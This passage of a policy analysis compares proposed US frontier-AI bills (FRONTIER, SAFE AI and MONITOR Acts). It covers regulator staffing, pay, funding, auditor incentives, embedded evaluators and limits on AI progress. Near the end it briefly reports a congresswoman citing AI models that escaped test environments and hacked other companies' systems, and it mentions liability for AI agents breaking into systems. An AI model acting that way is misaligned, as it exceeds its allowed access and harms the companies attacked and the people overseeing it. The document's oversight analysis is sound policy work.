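A longer or broader ban on working for developers after leaving the regulator would make officials less likely to do favours, but also make them harder to recruit. An engineer who leaves a job paying $600,000 a year to spend two years at a regulator that pays $400,000 gives up $400,000 in total. If she then cannot work for any frontier developer for a year and earns $300,000 elsewhere, her loss rises to $700,000. Many people who might have accepted a loss of $400,000 will turn the job down at that point.

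A one-year ban on joining a developer seems about right, applied only to officials who recently had a leading role in testing that developer's models. Since there are so few developers, the regulator could pay these officials' salaries for the first six months. If ten specialists on $400,000 left for those companies, this would cost $2 million a year. That is a small expense compared with losing recruits or leaving people to wonder whether a tester approved a model to get a job.

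Some people hold positions at a government body and an AI company at the same time. Paul Christiano has joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, while remaining a senior technical adviser at CAISI. At CAISI, he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. OpenAI probably gains a well-informed critic, and the recusal deals with the most obvious conflict of interest. But CAISI can no longer use one of its best-known experts for model evaluations, which are its main job.

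### What the permanent staff must be able to do

The regulator needs enough experts of its own to tell whether outsiders have done good work. Even Hadfield and Clark, who want private bodies to do most of the regulating, accept in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the government needs the expertise to judge those bodies' results. Without it, the threat to withdraw a body's licence would have little effect.

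Permanent staff should be able to repeat an auditor's tests in full, including the difficult step of getting a model to show its full abilities. In the earlier example, an auditor had reason to be honest if the chance of detection was above 21%. If a repeat always found a hidden flaw, the regulator could exceed that threshold by repeating a randomly chosen quarter of the audits. With 72 models a year and $1 million of computing for each, the 18 repeats would cost $18 million a year. Real tests will miss some flaws, so the regulator would have to repeat more audits or concentrate on the most capable models.

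They also need to read the original records, because a summary can leave out the one run in which a model did something alarming. Some of the work also requires secret information. In its proposal for a federal framework, OpenAI itself lists classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in biological and other weapons among the things no private company can match.

Decisions about how much risk to accept, which auditors to license and whether to stop a release should stay with officials whom Congress can question. The staff who advise them have to know the models well enough to disagree with a developer, and managers have to be willing to act on that disagreement. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying even though its analysts had calculated the risk of another crash three months before it happened.

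## Assessing the bills before Congress in December 2026

A legislator can judge whether a bill would produce a capable AI regulator from the few clauses that determine which body gets the job, who appoints and removes its head, what it may order or redefine, who tests the models, what it can pay staff, where its funding comes from, and when its duties start. News reports mostly cover what the regulator could order. The clauses on pay and funding are short and dull, and a drafter can omit them without attracting much attention, as happened with one of the current bills.

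### Where the bills came from

In the first week of December 2026, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft (a text published for comment before it is introduced) that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to join him. In July they and four colleagues introduced the frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, with three sponsors from each party. *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an entry in the legislation database LegiScan, lists no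 action after the House sent the bill to two committees. Trahan's November revision has no Republican sponsor, though she says she is still talking to Obernolte.

The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

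Another proposal was moving through the Senate in September, when Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce it within a week. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harm, and let the government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws. The proposal isn't among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues list in December.

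### What each bill provides

The table compares the December proposals with the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which is the clearest example of what a drafter can leave out. A dash means that Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the December bills doesn't cover that point, though the bill may still address it. IVOs are independent verification organisations, the licensed private auditors.

| Question | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, November | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
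|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which body? | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | A regulator in the Commerce Department | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | A regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who appoints its head? | The Commerce Secretary | — | — | — |
| Who can remove the head? | Silent | — | — | — |
| What may officials order? | Emergency suspension of a model | Blocking of dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Safety standards, blocking, limits on the pace of progress | Approval before every release of an advanced model |
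| What may they redefine? | Thresholds, but only upwards | — | — | — |
| Who tests the models? | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside companies | IVOs |
| Special pay? | Silent | — | — | — |
| Whose money? | Companies' registration fees; silent on anything more | — | — | — |
| When do duties start? | Officials' main rules due after 180 days, main company duties after a year | — | Emergency orders almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months | — |

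None of the three December proposals creates an independent agency. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss even the heads of an independent agency, but a regulator inside the Commerce Department also answers to a cabinet secretary whose main job is to promote American business. Under the SAFE AI Act, that secretary would personally decide whether to block a model. CAISI's experience in 2026 suggests that its testers might only learn of the decision after it was made.

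### How the new Under Secretary lost a budget

The June draft treated CAISI as the regulator and gave it the resources it would need. It authorised $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI pay technical experts above the standard scale. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists a subtitle on definitions and CAISI. Some of the draft's text came from the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, under which the Commerce Secretary appoints CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

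The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the work to an "Under Secretary". The only text creating that office is a definition, which names the post and adds "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". The bill doesn't authorise any money for the office, transfer any staff to it or let it pay salaries above the General Schedule.

The bill also has the secretary appoint the Under Secretary, whereas the president nominates the other Under Secretaries of Commerce and the Senate confirms them. This difference may be left over from the June draft, in which the secretary appointed CAISI's director, but it removes the one stage at which senators could have asked about the nominee's knowledge of AI. Since the bill doesn't restrict removal, the secretary could also dismiss the Under Secretary at any time.

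Congress can work around the lack of an authorisation by voting money to the office anyway, although House rules let any member object. The Commerce Department could lend the new office some staff in the meantime. The missing pay authority would be harder to work around, because an appropriation alone wouldn't let the Under Secretary offer anyone more than $197,200.

The bill lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. If two officials ran the register at a total cost of $700,000 a year and six companies registered, each company would pay about $117,000. The fees can't fund the staff who license auditors or read incident reports.

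Those people would have a lot to do in the first 180 days after the act became law. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of rules in that time, covering what developers' safety frameworks must contain, how IVOs get and lose their licences, and which changes to a model or framework are big enough to require new disclosures. The Under Secretary would also have to set up confidential channels for reporting incidents and catastrophic risks by the same deadline.

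The bill requires ordinary notice and comment for the rules, a process that took an average of two and a half years for the economically significant rules in Public Citizen's study. Even if the secretary appoints an Under Secretary on the first day, a typical federal hire takes about 100 days, so the first staff would arrive with 80 of the 180 days left. If the public gets 60 days to comment, the staff would have 20 days to write three sets of rules and respond to every important objection. White House review alone can take up to 90 days. An interim final rule would be quicker, but courts have often ruled that a tight deadline does not justify skipping public comment.

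If the rules were late, large developers would still have to publish safety frameworks a year after enactment. If officials hadn't yet said what a framework must contain, the companies would in practice decide that for themselves. The deadline for hiring an IVO, by contrast, would be delayed too, because the largest developers have a year from the day the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that can take on work. Assuming licensing takes three months after the rules are issued, those developers must have an IVO 21 months after enactment if the rules are on time, but almost four years after enactment if the rules take two and a half years.

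Hashim and colleagues mention a regulator in the Commerce Department but not its budget, pay or hiring powers, so their account doesn't establish whether Trahan's November revision fixed any of these problems. A revision that fixed them would authorise a sum for the office, give it special pay authority and transfer CAISI's existing testers to it, so that somebody could start on the rules in the first week.

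The gap may exist because Obernolte and Trahan were splitting a large package among committees. The sponsors said the July bill was part of the wider Great American AI Act framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and Obernolte has a separate bill that would authorise money for CAISI. But if Congress passed both bills as they stood that summer, it would authorise money for CAISI while assigning the duties to the Under Secretary.

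### Other choices in the July text

Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 deaths. At $13 million a life, roughly the figure the Transportation Department uses, the expected harm is $1.3 billion. A model worth $2 billion to its users would therefore pass, but if the chance were 2%, the expected harm would be $2.6 billion and it would fail. Nobody can currently tell a 1% chance of such a disaster from a 2% chance, so the result would depend largely on whose estimate the auditor accepted.

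The Under Secretary would have to decide whether an IVO's methods were good enough to make that estimate, but wouldn't make it for each model. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to revoke a licence if technical progress makes an IVO's methods obsolete. For both decisions, the Under Secretary would need people who could do the auditor's job themselves.

The threshold clause seems to contradict itself. It tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that pose catastrophic risks, taking into account gains in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. As training gets more efficient, that instruction will often call for a lower computing threshold than 10^26 operations. But the clause only permits increases. A developer could challenge a reduction and would almost certainly win. (The cross-references in this part are also wrong: they cite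 lettered subsections of a section that uses numbers. Congress can easily fix that, but it suggests haste.)

Parts of the July bill are better than its light-touch reputation suggests. Developers would have to send the Under Secretary quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. Fines for breaking the reporting rules could reach $1 million a day for each violation, so a month-long breach could cost about $30 million. A company that redacts a public report would have to give the Under Secretary the full version. But the clause on compliance audits makes this requirement less clear by granting the Under Secretary access to a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and a company that wanted to hide something would rely on that clause.

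State attorneys general could also sue under the act, which would help if federal officials chose not to enforce it. However, a state couldn't sue a company while the US Attorney General was suing it over the same violation, and any case the state had already started would stop. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore file a weak case and settle it cheaply.

### The SAFE AI Act's 18 months

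The SAFE AI Act would require much more of the government, and Hashim and colleagues think the act's biggest problem is the delay before most of it takes effect. If Congress passed it in July 2027, most of its measures would start in January 2029. Developers might have released six or more generations of models by then. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train when Congress voted would take about a fifth as many when the duties began. A new president would also take office in January 2029 and could appoint a Commerce Secretary who opposed the act.

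A shorter delay might not produce a working regulator any sooner. The FDA took 14 months just to start using its new pay scale, and the CFPB needed a year to open with staff from other agencies. Eighteen months would be fast for an agency that must write safety standards, hire evaluators and obtain security clearances for many of them. The FRONTIER Act allows only 180 days, which is much less realistic.

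The better solution is to start different duties at different times. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection need few officials and could start within weeks. Congress could give CAISI money and hiring powers on the day the act becomes law, so that it can spend the 18 months recruiting and testing. Congress could also let the agency issue its first standards as interim rules, as the Small Business Administration did for its pandemic loans.

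The act makes one exception to the delay, for the government's strongest power. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to halt dangerous models, long before most of the new experts arrived. For the first year or so, the secretary would have to rely on CAISI's few dozen employees, the security agencies and the companies themselves. That is still better than having no power in an emergency, but the early orders would be the most likely to rest on weak evidence, and a bad one could discredit the agency before it was fully running.

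The act's liability rules would need hardly any federal staff. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a company could sue the developer of an AI agent that broke into its systems. Courts would handle the cases even if the regulator was late or badly run. The rules might be hard to apply fairly to open-weight models, whose developers can't supervise what other people's copies do. Plaintiffs also can't collect more than the developer can pay.

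### Staff for the embedded evaluators

The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. Suppose each of six developers gets a team of eight: two specialists in each of biology, hacking and loss of control, plus a security engineer and a team leader. With another 16 people at headquarters to check the teams' work and cover for anyone ill or changing posts, the total staff would be 64. At $400,000 each, plus 30% for benefits and overheads, they would cost about $33 million a year.

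Sixty-four people is more than the few dozen CAISI has now, but fewer than the British institute's technical staff. The harder problem is finding people willing to spend years at a company's offices, testing models beside colleagues who earn several times as much. An evaluator who hopes to join that company might avoid difficult questions, and one who spends every day with its engineers might come to trust them too much.

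The Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with this partly by limiting how long an inspector can stay at one plant. Rotation would be more awkward in AI because the companies are direct rivals. An evaluator reassigned from OpenAI to Anthropic would know OpenAI's training methods and unreleased models. The agency could leave a gap between the two posts or move people only through headquarters, but either would require more staff.

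Testing before internal use also requires a workable definition of internal deployment. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and their researchers may try several of them in a week. If each version counted as a new deployment, the evaluators would either delay them all or approve most with little scrutiny. A sensible rule might require a test before a model gets access to the company's code or computing systems, or before more than a certain number of employees can use it.

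### Staff for limits on the pace of progress

The most unusual power in the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or restrict inputs to their development, such as computing power. CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think these clauses together would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. No earlier bill had directly addressed the possibility that AI systems will speed up their own development.

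Enforcing a limit on capabilities would require a reliable scale. Three Claude Sonnet models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index. If CAISI limited the increase from one model to the next to five points, the third model would break the limit with a rise of seven. But if each score could be wrong by three points in either direction, and the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the difference is about 4.2 points (the square root of 3² + 3²), so the true rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 11 points. A company facing a costly order would argue in court that its model might not have broken the limit.

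A limit on inputs would be easier to check, because inspectors can read computing records, but it would be less effective. If efficiency triples each year, a company can do the equivalent of three times as much training the following year without using more computing power. To hold progress steady, CAISI would have to cut the permitted amount to a third every year, a drastic demand on companies that have just paid for their data centres.

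CAISI would also have to decide what counts as "meaningful" oversight. A researcher who approves 400 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each. Whether that is enough probably depends on how dangerous the changes are and how often the researcher rejects one.

This work needs statisticians who can build tests that remain comparable over several years, inspectors who understand data centres, and a few people who have run large training projects. Fifteen people might be enough. With the evaluators, that makes 79 specialists, who would cost about $41 million a year. This is nearly three times CAISI's whole budget in 2026 but less than half of what the June draft would have authorised. The work set out in the SAFE AI Act is therefore affordable if the final text provides money and a way to pay these people.

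### Licensing under the MONITOR Act

Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, IVOs would do the testing, so the regulator would need fewer evaluators than under the SAFE AI Act. But the regulator would have to decide every case, and the system's effect would depend heavily on what happened when a decision was late.

Supporters can argue that licensing already exists informally. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls the testing framework that the administration reportedly finished in August "voluntary" in name only. A statute would at least give companies a formal decision to challenge. The White House might oppose it for that reason, since officials who can influence a release with a phone call would gain little from having to give written reasons.

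In September, Schiff had praised a somewhat different idea, placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators fit that description better than visiting auditors do, although much depends on what access an IVO would have.

### What companies and safety groups want

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors emphasise different things. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" and pointed to models that had escaped test environments and hacked other companies' systems, according to her office. Maloy stressed clear rules and room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Beyer said the bill's authors were still seeking advice from experts, so the details may change.

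Safety groups have mostly wanted binding standards, which the SAFE AI Act would provide but the revised FRONTIER Act would not. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for such standards in September. Safety groups have also disliked bills that override state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, appreciated the June draft as an "attempt" but was among those who raised objections in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

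Experienced readers disagreed about whether the June draft would override state laws. DLA Piper thought it could override three states' laws on frontier developers, while the Washington Examiner reported that it would leave several state laws in place, including one from Illinois. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

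Leading AI companies generally support a federal law, on terms that suit them. OpenAI's June proposal would have Congress copy the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from adding to them, an arrangement Khan reports as "reverse federalism". The proposal would also strengthen CAISI. One set of rules would save developers a lot of trouble, but a mistake in the federal law would apply everywhere until Congress corrected it.

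Anthropic's confidential draft, which Politico published in October, has attracted more criticism. It would let the government block a model only if the danger was imminent and very large, and would override some state laws. According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson told Politico that the bill set out proposals Anthropic had been making to legislators since June, and called them "sensible policies". Hashim argued that it was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and could prevent stronger regulation later.

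The comparison with the FRONTIER Act is fair, although both texts use the same figures for casualties and damage. The FRONTIER Act covers more ways of causing the harm than Anthropic's draft, including chemical and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight. Both texts let developers pay the people who check them, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act adds government licensing of IVOs for the largest companies.

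Another weakness in Anthropic's draft is its reporting deadline. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger. If they noticed the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment, the 72 hours would not start for another seven weeks. A responsible evaluator would report it at once, but the law should require every evaluator to do so.

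*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the reaction was strong enough for Anthropic to promise to revise the draft, and quotes safety advocates describing themselves as "viscerally angry". The episode suggests that companies don't always get what they ask for. It also shows why a regulator's supporters in Congress need their own drafters, because the company had a complete bill ready when most legislators had only general ideas.

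Critics of federal regulation object to nearly all of these proposals. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. Some in industry opposed even the Great American AI Act. The critics' concern about China applies especially to limits on the pace of progress, which would bind American developers and leave foreign ones free to catch up. The SAFE AI Act's supporters would need to show either that other countries would accept similar limits or that the danger was great enough to justify acting alone. The objection is much weaker against incident reports and security checks, because they hardly slow developers down.

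### The bills' chances

None of these bills is likely to become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats then take control of Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings, which makes a serious debate much more likely. A law will still be unlikely, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto anything that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

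The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, which Hashim and colleagues call a start. Its pacing power may be the hardest provision to keep if Maloy has to persuade colleagues who worry about China. The MONITOR Act has a determined Senate sponsor but no Republican sponsor so far. Its licensing system would probably need the president's support, and he already has much of the influence it would create.

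The June draft never had good prospects. ArentFox Schiff reported opposition from some in industry and from several members of Congress, including leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission. The FRONTIER Act, which succeeded the draft, started with the broadest support of any of these bills, but the new version dropped the override of state laws that Obernolte had wanted from the beginning. That may well be why he hasn't signed on. His absence suggests a compromise in which Republicans would accept a regulator with real powers and Democrats would accept some limits on the states.

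Such a deal would be risky for Democrats if the federal regulator had no money or staff, because they would be giving up state enforcement and getting little federal enforcement in return. They could require that the override of state laws take effect only after the regulator had issued its main rules and filled a minimum number of technical posts. A president who wanted to free companies from state laws would then have a reason to hire the staff.

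Public opinion could change the calculation before 2029, and a serious accident could change it faster. Transformer's poll for its series on the 2028 election found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. In the same series, Republican Nathaniel Moran argued that his party should offer safeguards that still let the country move fast.

Congress can start building a regulator's staff without waiting for any of these bills to pass. It has to pass spending laws every year, and one of them could triple CAISI's budget and raise the 15-person limit on NIST's special pay authority. Neither change would give CAISI power over developers, but a regulator created in 2027 or 2028 would then start with experienced people and could meet the 180-day and 18-month deadlines much more easily.
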